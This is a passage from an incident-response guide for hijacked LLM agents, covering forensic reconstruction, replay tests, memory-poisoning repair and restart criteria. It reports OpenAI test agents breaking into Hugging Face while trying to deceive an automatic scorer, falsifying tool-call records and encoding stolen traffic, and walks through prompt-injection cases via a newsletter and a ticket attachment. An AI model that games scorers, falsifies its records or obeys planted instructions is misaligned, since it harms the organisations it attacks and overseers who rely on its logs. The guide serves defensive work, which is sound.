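The log records an attachment but not its contents, so the investigator should get the sent message from the mail server and check which of the 40 records it contains. The summary the employee received is also worth reading, because it may show whether the assistant concealed what it had done.

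### What the session could have done

The session in the example read 40 customer records, but its database key could open every customer record. To determine what the session could access, investigators need its permissions at the time, so responders save them before revoking anything. Investigators also need to include any password or key that the agent read.

They can then sort the data the session could reach into three groups: data it accessed, data it may have accessed, and data it did not access. They can put data in the last group only if a log would have recorded any access to it. If the database logs every query, investigators can rule out the records that no query returned. If the calendar keeps no record of reads, every appointment stays in the middle group, even without evidence that the agent read any.

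Investigators also have to sort any use of the credentials outside the session in the same way. In the earlier example, the database team revoked the database key 90 minutes after containment, and a thief who had copied the key could have used it until then. The period under investigation therefore ends when the residual exposure ends.

### The agent's explanation and its reasoning

The agent's explanation of why it sent the list is weak evidence, as the UK AISI tests showed. The model has no separate record of how it produced its earlier output, so it writes a plausible explanation from the text in its context, which still includes the attacker's instructions.

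Asking the agent why it acted as it did can give investigators a useful lead if the answer names a message they have overlooked. They should first save the original context, then ask a copy of the session that has no working tools, and check the answer against the log.

A reasoning trace, the working text that some models produce before they act, is better evidence because it dates from the time of the action. However, suppliers of hosted models often provide only a summary of the trace, or nothing, and even a full trace can omit what mattered, as many did in the UK tests.

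A trace is therefore more informative when it mentions a cause than when it does not. If the assistant's trace includes "the newsletter says to send the customer list", that strongly supports the account based on the log. The newsletter may still be the cause even if the trace never mentions it.

### Replaying the session without the suspect text

Investigators can test a suspected cause by replaying the session repeatedly from the same starting point. Half the runs should include the suspect text, and the other half should replace it with harmless text of similar length, so that the attacker's instructions are the only important difference. Simulated tools should return the responses recorded in the log, so that no run sends real mail.

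The comparison is useful only if the harmful action recurs in at least some runs with the text. It may not recur if the supplier has changed the model, if part of the original context is missing, or if the attack succeeds only occasionally. If the action does not occur with or without the text, investigators cannot determine from the replay whether the newsletter caused it in the original session.

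A simple rule is to look for at least five recurrences with the text and none without it, over equal numbers of runs. If the text made no difference, each recurrence would be equally likely to come from either version, so the chance that all five came from the version with the text would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. The number of runs this takes depends on how often the attack works.

| How often the action recurs with the text | Runs of each version for a 95% chance of five recurrences |
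|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 50% | 16 |
| 10% | 89 |

At one minute per run, the runs in the last row take about three hours in total for both versions. A team could set 16 runs of each version as its standard and reserve 89 for critical incidents. It should choose the number before the runs start, because investigators who stop as soon as they like the result will find causes that are not there.

If the agent also takes the action without the newsletter text, something else can cause it. The context may still contain a false memory entry or another planted message, or the model may tend to act this way on its own. Removing the newsletter would then not make the agent safe.

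A replay is most useful when the text the agent read only loosely matches what it did, for example when a document vaguely encourages assistants to "share relevant records". In the six-line example, the matching address already makes the newsletter the likely cause. A replay cannot identify who wrote the newsletter or explain calls that a thief made with a stolen token.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face

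Real investigations can involve far more than six lines. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, using a test called ExploitGym, when its agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outsider was steering the agents, so this was not a hijack. OpenAI describes their actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test.

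The two companies began investigating separately.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have compromised an internal server. They take it offline, preserve its storage and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
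| 9–13 July | Agents carry out the actions that Hugging Face later reconstructs |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by AI agents of unknown origin |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity by internal accounts leads OpenAI to another ExploitGym run |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |

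At Hugging Face, an LLM that sorts security alerts helped detect the attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), connecting several signals revealed the compromise. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the company's later report, explains that this connection came late because the alerts from several security tools during the attack did not get high enough priority for anyone to put them together.

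OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. In June, responders found that agents were using the internal server as a message board. But when staff were fixing the server in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of this finding. The repairs addressed a technical flaw but left the agents' behaviour largely unexplained, and the tests resumed two days after the server went offline.

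OpenAI and Hugging Face eventually connected their investigations through matching identifiers. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and that its own investigation had found one of OpenAI's server names and the same outside account. Responders to a hijack should keep a list of such identifiers, because another organisation can search for them without seeing the rest of the evidence.

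#### How Hugging Face rebuilt the attack

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions and grouped them into roughly 6,280 clusters. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the company's summary of its method. While stopping the intrusion, staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. Staff matched the logged actions to commands and then to records from Hugging Face's own systems, much as in the six-line example.

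The agents had encoded much of their traffic, so it was unreadable even where the logs had captured it. According to noze, a plain search of the logs recovered only 25% of the secrets the agents had taken, while reproducing the encoding recovered four times as many. Responders who scan a hijacked session's text for exposed passwords should therefore look for encoded passages as well.

Hugging Face used other records to limit its estimate of the damage. The agents had read an internal database, but network logs ruled out bulk copying from it. The company also compared its published software with the expected hashes and found no changes. It could rule out bulk copying and software changes only because it had suitable records from before the attack.

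#### The outside investigation at OpenAI

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behavior in the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three people spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 of AI computing credits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

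The choice of transcripts affected what the investigators could see. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 from agents that had interacted with the main message board. A search based on what investigators already know tends to confirm it, so a hijack investigation should follow the wider approach and include every session that read the planted email, whether or not it misbehaved.

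The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked the method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI retrieved exact times. To test for missing records, they chose 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the gaps came from containers that had reset.

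A team investigating an email assistant can copy that test by choosing 100 mail server records at random and looking for each in the gateway's log. If the team finds all 100, it can be 95% confident that the gateway missed no more than about 3% of calls.

METR estimated that agents had deliberately falsified some tool-call records in more than 7% of the transcripts, which is a strong reason to begin the investigation with the connected systems' logs.

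The two investigations disagreed about why the agents acted as they did. Hugging Face, which did not have OpenAI's transcripts, inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. METR had better evidence of motive, although it relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts. Hugging Face could use tool-side logs to establish in detail what the agents did, but it had to guess why.

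METR also traced part of the cause to the test. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the required way, and agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. An investigation of a hijacked session should look for similar background conditions, such as an instruction to finish every request by any means, since these may remain after responders remove the planted text.

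OpenAI stopped all use of the main model on 25 July, four days before METR's first visit. This was a reasonable safety measure, but it prevented the outside investigators from using replays to test their explanations on the model behind about 95% of the agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved. Customers face the same problem when a supplier retires a model version, so a request to preserve logs should also ask for continued access to that version.

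### Using AI as the investigator

Hugging Face used AI agents to rebuild the timeline and list the affected credentials, and estimates that they did in hours what would usually take days. METR believed it could not have completed its own investigation in the available time without AI, but it also found serious errors in the AI's work. One AI analyst missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

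AI analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were investigating. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private code under a harmless description, and the AI analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. For the analysis, METR had used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. METR found no specific case of the model lying but could not rule out that it had deliberately presented a misleading picture.

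*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how much such investigators miss, because it was a controlled test. The researchers gave 23 models copies of the disks from 10 compromised machines, together with alerts and scan results from a security product. They had attacked the machines themselves over real networks, in scenarios they chose by studying 372 compromised cloud machines. Each model had to report what had happened and plan the repairs. Three AI judges scored the reports against 280 checkpoints.

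No model fully detected and remedied the compromise of any machine. The table gives average scores for five of the models. "Persistence" is how an attacker keeps access after a restart or clean-up, such as through a scheduled job or an added login key.

| Model | Detection, all problems | Detection, persistence | Repair plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79% | 68% | 66% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78% | 79% | 54% |
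| GLM-5.1 | 76% | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71% | 71% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 49% | 32% |

The models followed up alerts well but seldom searched the rest of the disk, where 60% to 70% of the attackers' actions had left traces without triggering an alert. Their repair plans typically began correctly, by stopping a malicious process or deleting a file, but left out later steps such as replacing leaked credentials or blocking the attacker's outbound connection. For a hijacked agent, those omissions could leave the attacker with working access.

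The models were still far better than the conventional scanner in the study, which scored 2% on detecting persistence. The newer models now available would probably score higher, since most model families in the study improved from one version to the next. The study tested disks rather than agent sessions, so its percentages do not predict how well a model would trace a planted instruction through a transcript. Its results support using AI to search and organise evidence while a person decides when the investigation is complete.

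That person should require the AI investigator to cite a record number for every claim, and should personally check the records used to determine the incident's cause and reach. The instructions should ask for items that no alert mentions, such as every memory entry, mail rule, scheduled job and key created during the session. That person can test the AI by adding five invented suspicious records to a copy of the log and counting how many it finds. The AI should have no working tool credentials, like any model used to examine planted text, and should preferably be a different model from the one under investigation.

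The model chosen for the investigation may also refuse the work. When Hugging Face submitted the attackers' commands to commercial models, safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. In SecRespond, Claude Opus 4.7 refused every attempt on one of the 10 machines, so its averages cover only nine.

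Hugging Face now advises other organisations to vet such a model and have it ready before an incident, and *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) explains how to set one up. The advice suits Hugging Face's business of hosting open models, but results from SecRespond support it. GLM-5.1, an earlier version of the model Hugging Face used, scored close to the best commercial model on detection. A smaller organisation could instead arrange access through a forensic firm or agree an exemption with its model supplier. Either way, it should test the arrangement on an old attack log beforehand, because a refusal during an incident could waste hours.

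## Removing the cause and returning the agent to service

Deleting the newsletter that hijacked the email assistant does not make the assistant safe to restart, because copies of the text may remain in other mailboxes, a search index or the assistant's memory. The 07:00 job will start 500 new sessions that can read those copies, and any of these sessions could be hijacked if the scaffolding loads a copy into it.

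### Where planted text survives

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) recommends a "state-aware" response, in which responders rebuild everything that can influence the agent from known-good copies kept where the agent could not have altered them. Matsuoka based this recommendation on published attacks and incidents and did not test the recovery steps. The table applies the approach to the email assistant and a coding agent. In the table, a document index is a searchable copy of passages from many files, and a skill file contains instructions for one kind of task.

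| Place | How a new session picks up the text | How to clean or rebuild it | How to stop it coming back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | The assistant reads unread mail | Move every copy to an isolated folder, including copies in archives and shared mailboxes | Block the sender and hold similar messages |
| Document index | A search returns the passage | Remove the source document, then rebuild the index from approved files | Pause automatic indexing until the sources are clean |
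| Memory store | The scaffolding loads stored entries | Reverse the hijacked sessions' changes, or restore an earlier copy | Keep the store read-only until testing ends |
| Summary | The scaffolding loads a shortened version of earlier work | Discard it and write a new one from clean material | Delete cached copies |
| Skill file | The agent opens it for a matching task | Reinstall the approved version and check its hash | Remove the agent's permission to edit it |
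| Tool description | The scaffolding adds it to the context | Restore the approved text, or disconnect the tool | Require approval for every change |
| Startup file | A command runs before the user types anything | List every startup command and replace the file | Remove the agent's permission to edit it |
| Another agent's notes | The other agent passes them on | Clean that agent's stores in the same way | Keep the two agents apart until both pass their tests |

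Responders should clean the original material before anything derived from it. If they delete the passage from the index but leave the newsletter in a shared mailbox, the next indexing job will copy the passage back.

Startup files are easy to miss. Matsuoka describes Mini Shai-Hulud, malware that compromised about 323 software packages in May 2026. The malware added a command to a coding agent's settings so that it ran again at the start of every session. Clearing the conversation or replacing the model would have left that command in place.

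Other agents can undo a clean-up. Suppose the assistant and the reminder agent exchange notes every hour. If responders clean only the assistant, the reminder agent will send the false entry back within the hour. Responders should turn off the exchange on both sides, clean both agents and test each one separately before reconnecting them. If the reminder agent belongs to another department that cannot clean it until Monday, the assistant can return to service earlier but must stay disconnected from it.

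Restoring a backup can also bring the text back. If the newsletter arrived on 1 March and the team discovered the hijack on 20 March, a backup from 19 March is unsafe, and responders need one from before the text arrived. Matsuoka advises keeping at least one copy offline or under separate administration, because an attacker may use the agent's access to damage its backups.

### Repairing memory

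Wiping the memory store is the surest way to remove a false entry, but employees lose everything useful the assistant had stored. Removing only the false entry is difficult. *MemSecBench* (2026) tested selective repair on 24 combinations of memory system, scaffolding and model. After a successful attack, the repair removed the bad memory and preserved the good ones in only 56.1% of cases. More of the failures came from damaging good memories than from leaving bad ones in place.

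Recovery depends heavily on knowing which memory entry is poisoned. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that the agent behaved normally again in more than 90% of cases after the poisoned record was deleted from the store and the search repeated. The researchers knew where the record was because they had planted it. With a filter that tried to clean memories without that knowledge, the attack still affected about 26% of cases, compared with 65% with no defence.

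*memorywire* (2026) reports a similar problem with detectors that look for suspicious content. Its developers planted 30 false entries in a memory store and scored several ways of recovering it. They took the harmonic mean of the share of false entries removed and the share of useful memory kept, then multiplied it by a measure of how well the repair stops the false entries from returning. A repair that removes 90% of the false entries and keeps 80% of the useful memory scores 0.85 if none return, but 0.42 if the measure of preventing their return is 0.5. Detectors alone scored 0.036 because a plausible false fact does not look like an attack. Records of where each entry came from helped most. The developers wrote both the software and the benchmark, so the ranking needs an outside check, but the reason for it is convincing.

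Responders should start from the log of memory changes. They list every session that read the newsletter, find each entry those sessions created or changed, and restore the old values. They then search for later entries that repeat the false details, since a clean session may have copied a false address into a new note. If the log is incomplete, it is safer to restore the whole store to its state before the newsletter arrived and have employees add back what they need.

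Some agents also save completed tasks as examples for future work. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) warns that such an agent can store a harmful action as a success and then imitate it. Responders should delete any example saved from a hijacked session, even if it contains none of the attacker's wording. Telling the agent to ignore a false memory is no substitute for deleting it. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes how an agent can return to the harmful behaviour as long as it can still retrieve the entry.

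Deleted information may leave traces in an agent's active plans, summaries and cached text, according to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026). The survey describes a test that compares an agent that read and then deleted some information with one that never saw it. Responders can run a similar comparison by giving identical tasks to the repaired agent and a new copy with no history. If only the repaired agent uses the attacker's address, the clean-up was incomplete.

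### Undoing the agent's actions

Cleaning the agent does not repair the mail server or the customer database. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies actions that change something as reversible, compensable or irreversible. The examples and decision-makers below are for the email assistant.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Remedy | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Staff can restore the earlier state exactly | The assistant marked a message as read | Mark it as unread | Mail administrator |
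| Compensable | A further action makes the result acceptable | The assistant sent a customer the wrong meeting time | Send a correction | Business owner |
| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or it costs too much | The assistant sent customer records to an attacker | Limit the harm, for example by warning the customers | Privacy officer and senior management |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the person restoring it has the authority to do so, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed version. A log may not meet the first condition if it shows that the assistant deleted a message but not what the message contained. Once a customer list has left the organisation, the third condition cannot be met, even if there is a backup.

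A successful restoration can still erase other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of reversing an agent's edits to files. Restoring the whole file brought back the original text but erased a colleague's later edits. Merging the versions preserved the colleague's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. Before restoring a customer record, staff should check whether anyone has changed it since the hijack.

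Assigning the classes also takes judgement. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 agent tools on a five-level scale. When Sufi later reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were more severe. Responders should write down what they assumed about recovery and about who saw the result. For example, *Revisable by Design* classes a settled payment as irreversible, but a regular supplier, unlike an attacker, will probably return money that arrived by mistake.

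Staff should usually undo linked actions in reverse order. Suppose the agent created a mail folder, moved 30 messages into it and then set a rule to empty the folder every night. Staff should remove the rule, return the messages and then delete the folder. *POLAR* (2026) traces this approach to a 1987 database method called the Saga pattern, which newer agent systems have adopted. During an incident, a person or a reviewed script should undo the actions under a separate account, because the agent is not yet trustworthy.

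Some changes can be reversed only if the software saves the necessary information first. The tools in *CoAgent* (2026) do this just before each change, for example by copying a database before deleting it. A gateway could do the same for the assistant's changes to mail and memory. External email and completed payments cannot be reversed, so they are the strongest candidates for approval beforehand.

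### Fixing the weakness

The agent was vulnerable because a single session could read strangers' mail, open customer records and send attachments outside the organisation. If responders remove only the newsletter that caused the hijack, another attacker can exploit the same weakness with a new one.

Matsuoka recounts that in July 2025 an attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to put a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon Q, a coding assistant. A syntax error kept the instruction from running. AWS removed the instruction and revoked the token. If the token had stayed active, the attacker could have inserted another instruction in the next release.

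Prompt injection has no complete fix of this kind. Matsuoka cites a study in which Nasr and colleagues tailored attacks to 12 defences against prompt injection and similar manipulation. The attacks defeated most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although attack success rates for many of them were originally reported as near zero. A better filter or a firmer system instruction may help, but it shouldn't be the only change before a restart.

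Restrictions outside the model are more dependable than written warnings. In one experiment that Matsuoka discusses, a written warning cut an attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. Isolating the agent from the systems it needed to infect cut the full attack's success rate to zero, but none of the 82 public configurations the researchers could read had that isolation switched on.

The team could remove the assistant's access to the customer database in any session that reads outside mail. Employees would then have to look up customers themselves or use a second agent that cannot read email. Alternatively, the assistant could keep its access but ask for approval before sending anything outside once it has opened a customer record. The team can use the logs to count how many of the 10,000 daily requests would need approval. Someone can review 20 a day properly, but if there are 2,000, people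 will soon approve them by reflex, and separating the tools is better.

Neither change would stop an attacker from hiding a deadline email, because that attack uses only the mailbox. The owner has to decide whether the assistant is useful enough to justify that risk. Labelling messages without marking them as read would be an easy way to reduce the risk.

### What zero failures in a test means

Before restarting the repaired assistant, the team should test it by replaying the newsletter and variants of it with simulated tools. A run fails if the assistant completes the harmful action. If no run fails, the team still has to judge how much confidence that result justifies.

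If the attack works with probability *p* in each run and the runs are independent, the chance that the attack never succeeds in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest success rate consistent with a clean result at 95% confidence, which is approximately 3/*n*.

| Runs with no failures | Highest plausible success rate | Hijacks if the attacker emails 500 employees once |
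|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | Up to about 70 |
| 60 | 4.9% | Up to about 24 |
| 300 | 1.0% | Up to about 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Up to about 1 or 2 |

Twenty clean runs are therefore weak evidence for an assistant with 500 users. Sixty clean runs can still show an improvement. If the newsletter hijacked the agent in 10% of runs before the repair, the chance of 60 clean runs without any improvement would be about 0.2%.

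The limits in the table apply only to the attack, model and settings that the team tested. Running one newsletter 300 times doesn't show how the agent would respond to different wording. Running 300 variants once each is more informative, but it covers only the kinds of variant the testers thought of. Attackers also keep trying. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 independent attempts, even without learning from the failures.

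A reasonable minimum for the assistant is 60 runs of the original newsletter and 300 variants, which takes six hours at one minute per run. If any run fails, the team should not restart the assistant until they have explained the failure. Repeating the test until it passes would invalidate the result.

The team should also record what prevented each attack. Suppose the model obeys the planted text in 12 of the 300 variants and the gateway blocks all 12 messages. No harmful action succeeded, but the variants tested the gateway only 12 times. A script should therefore send forbidden calls directly to the gateway by every available route, including sub-agents, automatic retries and any command line. If the gateway applies a fixed rule, finding an unprotected route matters more than repeating the same call hundreds of times.

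### Criteria for restarting

Key practice 7, "Verify and Strengthen Containment Before Resuming SI Agent Activity", is the only Recover-stage practice in the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA. The guidance mainly concerns agents that misbehave without an attacker, but the two requirements in the practice's title also suit hijacks. The team should confirm that the earlier containment still holds and make at least one restriction tighter than it was before the incident. In OpenAI's July tests, agents began attacking Hugging Face two days after the tests restarted, which shows the danger of resuming too early.

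The assistant may return when the team has evidence for each of these points:

- Responders have cleaned or rebuilt every place where the text could persist.
- Services refuse the old credentials, and the new ones allow less.
- The replay tests and the scripted gateway tests produced no completed harmful action.
- The repaired assistant still passes after a restart, a new memory summary, a restored backup and a renewed exchange with the reminder agent.
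- The stop control works on the new version.
- The assistant completes an agreed share of ordinary tasks, such as 95 out of 100.

Matsuoka recommends the fourth check because contamination can return through any of those events. The last check also matters for security, because employees who find the repaired assistant useless may turn to an unregistered agent.

The head of office services, as business owner, should sign the decision after the security lead confirms the evidence. For a critical incident, a senior executive should sign instead. The plan needs to name these people in advance. The example responsibility table in the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) makes the incident commander accountable for taking a model offline but has no entry for bringing one back. The signed record should list the remaining risks, including the highest plausible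 success rate from the tests.

Matsuoka also advises returning network and messaging access in steps. The periods below are examples.

| Stage | Users | What the assistant may do | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five test accounts | Use every tool with invented data | 1 day |
| 2 | 25 employees | Read and summarise mail | 2 working days |
| 3 | 100 employees | Also draft and label mail | 3 working days |
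| 4 | All 500 employees | Also send mail, with approval where the new rule requires it | 30 days of closer monitoring |

Closer monitoring is practical while the agent has few users. At the 2% false alarm rate in the earlier worked example, alerting on a single warning signal would produce about ten false alarms a day for 25 users, which one analyst could check in under two hours. At stage 3 there would be about 40 a day, or nearly seven hours' work. At stage 4, the team would have to go back to requiring two signals for most alerts and keep single-signal alerts for the new outside-mail rule.

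Two days without incident at stage 2 would cover about 1,000 requests. That would be good evidence that the assistant works normally but little evidence that it resists attacks, since there may have been no attacks in those requests. The team should send harmless test attacks to the pilot accounts at every stage. If one succeeds, the team moves the assistant back a stage and looks for the cause.

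### Contingency plans and lessons learned

Clause b of IR-4 matters here because pressure to restart the agent grows while people do its work. Suppose the shared customer mailbox receives 400 messages a day and the two clerks can answer 300, so the backlog grows by 100 a day. If the contingency plan allows a backlog of no more than 300, the organisation has three days to finish the repair, add staff or find a limited substitute. A spare assistant with read-only tools and no memory could sort the messages while the clerks write the replies, provided it has passed the same replay tests.

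CP-10, the SP 800-53 control on recovery, requires organisations to restore a system to a known state within a deadline they set. For an agent, the "known state" should include its memory, skill files and tool descriptions as well as its software. If the team is likely to miss the deadline, the business owner should extend the manual process or approve a limited service rather than shorten the tests, which would transfer the risk to the customers whose records the agent can open.

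For the lessons learned under clause c, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends a review that does not look for someone to blame, followed by actions with owners and deadlines that someone tracks until they are complete. For the newsletter incident, the list might look like this:

| Finding | Change | Owner | Deadline | Evidence of completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search index restored the newsletter after staff had deleted it | Add the index to the clean-up procedure | Office automation team | 7 days | In a drill, a deleted test passage does not return |
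| A mail administrator deleted a forwarding rule before anyone copied it | Train administrators to save changes before reversing them | Head of mail services | 30 days | Administrators save the rule in an unannounced exercise |
| One session could open customer records and send mail outside | Require approval for that combination | Business owner | Before stage 1 | The gateway holds every scripted attempt |
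| The release tests contained no newsletters | Add the 300 variants | Testing team | Before the next release | A dated test report |

The team has to make the third change before the restart because it closes the weakness the attacker used. It can make the first and second changes after the restart, but should begin them while the details are fresh. If the team misses a deadline, the business owner should decide whether the assistant can stay at its current stage, and record the reason.

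## Recording, measuring and reporting the incident

By the time an agent is back in service, the evidence of the response is scattered across the gateway's log, several administrators' consoles and an analyst's notes. IR-5 requires the organisation to track and document incidents, so someone has to gather this evidence into one record. Most of its readers will have taken no part in the response, such as an assessor who checks it a year later or a customer's lawyer.

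### What the record contains

Suppose a company sells cloud software and uses an agent to answer support tickets. The agent reads and writes tickets with an OAuth token and looks up customer accounts with an API key. An attacker posing as a customer opens a ticket whose attachment contains instructions for the agent to look up other customers' accounts and post the details in that ticket. The table shows the finished record of this incident.

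| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Incident and session | Incident 412, session 7731. A search found no other session that had read the text |
| Agent | Production support agent, working through the ticket queue under its own identity |
| Model and configuration | Supplier's model version, system instructions version 14, hashes of the tool descriptions, copy of the memory store |
| Planted text | Attachment to ticket 58210, kept in a sealed evidence file with its hash |
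| Tools called | 69 calls between the first misuse and the suspension: 38 for ordinary tickets, 27 that read other customers' accounts and 4 that posted the results |
| Credentials | Refresh token, dead at 09:31; access token, dead at 09:40; account API key, dead at 09:52 |
| Reach | Every open ticket and all 4,000 customer accounts, including those of two federal agencies |
| Data disclosed | 27 accounts, three of them belonging to one agency |
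| Decisions | The analyst on duty declared the incident and suspended the session. The head of the account team approved replacing the key, although billing reports would fail for ten minutes |
| Cause | Planted text. The attachment names the ticket in which the agent posted the data. Confidence: high |
| Missing evidence | The supplier provided no reasoning trace |

People tend to leave the agent's configuration out of the incident record, though they may need it months later. Without the model's version number, nobody could tell why a later replay fails to reproduce the attack. The same is true of the system instructions, which a developer may rewrite the day after the incident.

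The entry for each decision should include the reason for it and what the person making it knew at the time. Replacing the key disrupted billing, and a reviewer who sees only the failed reports could conclude that the account team made a mistake. The record should also keep early beliefs that turned out to be wrong. If the analyst wrongly suspected a stolen token at 09:24, a later entry should correct this without overwriting the original.

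Microsoft notes in its advice on AI incidents that an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating a single defect, and that privacy settings can limit the available evidence. The last two fields of the record should therefore allow several causes, each with a level of confidence, and list the evidence that investigators could not obtain.

The team should keep the planted text in a sealed file that only investigators can open, because any LLM it uses to summarise tickets or sort incident records could follow the instructions in that text. The main record should describe the text in a sentence and link to the file.

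### The worked case

The times below come from the gateway, the ticket service and the account database, with their clocks corrected to agree.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:02 | The agent reads the attachment |
| 09:04 | The agent looks up another customer's account, which is the first misuse |
| 09:16 | An alert reports account lookups unrelated to the ticket |
| 09:20 | The scaffolding obtains a new access token, valid for 60 minutes |
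| 09:24 | The analyst declares an incident |
| 09:27 | The analyst suspends the session |
| 09:31 | An administrator revokes the refresh token |
| 09:40 | The ticket service blocks the access token |
| 09:52 | The account team replaces the API key, and the old key stops working |

The team checked for queued jobs, sub-agents and other surviving work and found none, so the containment time is 09:27 and the team can now calculate its main measures. The last column shows what the results would have been if the ticket service had been unable to block the access token, which would then have worked until it expired at 10:20.

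| Measure | From | To | Minutes | Minutes without the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection time | 09:04 | 09:16 | 12 | 12 |
| Alert to suspension | 09:16 | 09:27 | 11 | 11 |
| Residual exposure | 09:27 | 09:52 | 25 | 53 |
| First misuse to last dead credential | 09:04 | 09:52 | 48 | 76 |

The last measure is the sum of the other three. The formula given earlier bases residual exposure on the credential that survives longest after containment. The refresh token survived for 4 minutes, the access token for 13 and the API key for 25. Without the block, the access token would have survived longest, at 53 minutes.

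These figures assume that nobody used the refresh token to obtain another access token before 09:31. The team can confirm this from the authorization server's log. If the log were missing and the service could not block tokens, the team would have to assume that a thief obtained an access token just before 09:31, valid until 10:31. The residual exposure would then be 64 minutes and the total 87.

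The agent made three calls a minute, so it made 69 calls in the 23 minutes between the first misuse and the suspension. Someone has to review all of them because the agent kept answering ordinary tickets while it worked for the attacker. At two minutes per call, the review takes about two hours and 20 minutes. The gateway's log should contain 69 calls. If it has only 60, either the agent slowed down or the log is incomplete.

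The 69 calls don't include anything a thief did outside the session. To find that activity, the team has to check the ticket service's log until 09:40 and the account database's log until 09:52 for requests that the gateway never sent.

The timeline also shows that the analyst spent eight of the 11 minutes between alert and suspension deciding whether this was an incident. Pausing a session doesn't require that decision. If the analyst had paused the session at 09:16, there would have been 33 fewer calls to review, and the scaffolding would not have obtained a new token at 09:20.

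Revoking the refresh token sooner would not have reduced the residual exposure, because the API key stayed valid for 21 minutes longer. Replacing the key at 09:35 would have cut the exposure to 13 minutes, the time for which the access token remained valid. The team should therefore work on the account team's response first and the ticket service's second.

### Measures that mislead

IR-8, the control on incident response plans, requires the plan to include metrics but lets the organisation choose them, and some obvious choices reward the wrong behaviour.

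Residual exposure can mislead a team that uses it alone. If the analyst had suspended the session at 09:16 and all other times had stayed the same, residual exposure would have risen from 25 minutes to 36, even though the attacker would have controlled the agent for 11 fewer minutes. Suspending the session at 09:50 would have cut residual exposure to two minutes but been far worse for the customers. The time from first misuse until the last credential stopped working is 48 minutes in all three cases, so both measures belong in the report, along with the time from alert to suspension.

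In this incident, only three minutes passed between declaration and suspension. A team judged on that figure could improve it by declaring incidents later. Measuring from the alert instead removes the incentive to delay the declaration.

Measured detection time depends on how thoroughly the team investigates. If they recheck the logs and find that the same attacker misused the agent two days earlier, the detection time rises from 12 minutes to more than 2,800. The team should record both figures and the date of the change, and managers should not treat the increase as a failure by the investigators, because it reflects a more complete investigation. The published average leaves out undetected attacks, so it makes detection look faster than it is.

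With only a few incidents, it is better to list every detection time than to report an average. If five incidents have detection times of 9, 11, 12, 15 and 7,200 minutes, the mean is about 24 hours, which is not close to any of them. The median is 12 minutes, which does not reflect the attacker who went undetected for five days.

The number of incidents is even harder to interpret. It could rise because of more attacks, a weaker model or a better detector, and it could fall because staff have stopped reporting.

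Drills provide cleaner data than real incidents because the organiser knows exactly when the misuse began. IR-3(3), an enhancement on testing, requires organisations to use test data to produce metrics that are accurate, consistent and reproducible. FedRAMP does not include it in any of its classes. A team could run the support agent's timeline as a drill every quarter and compare the results. It should keep drill results separate from those of real incidents, since people respond faster when they half expect a test.

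### Using records across incidents

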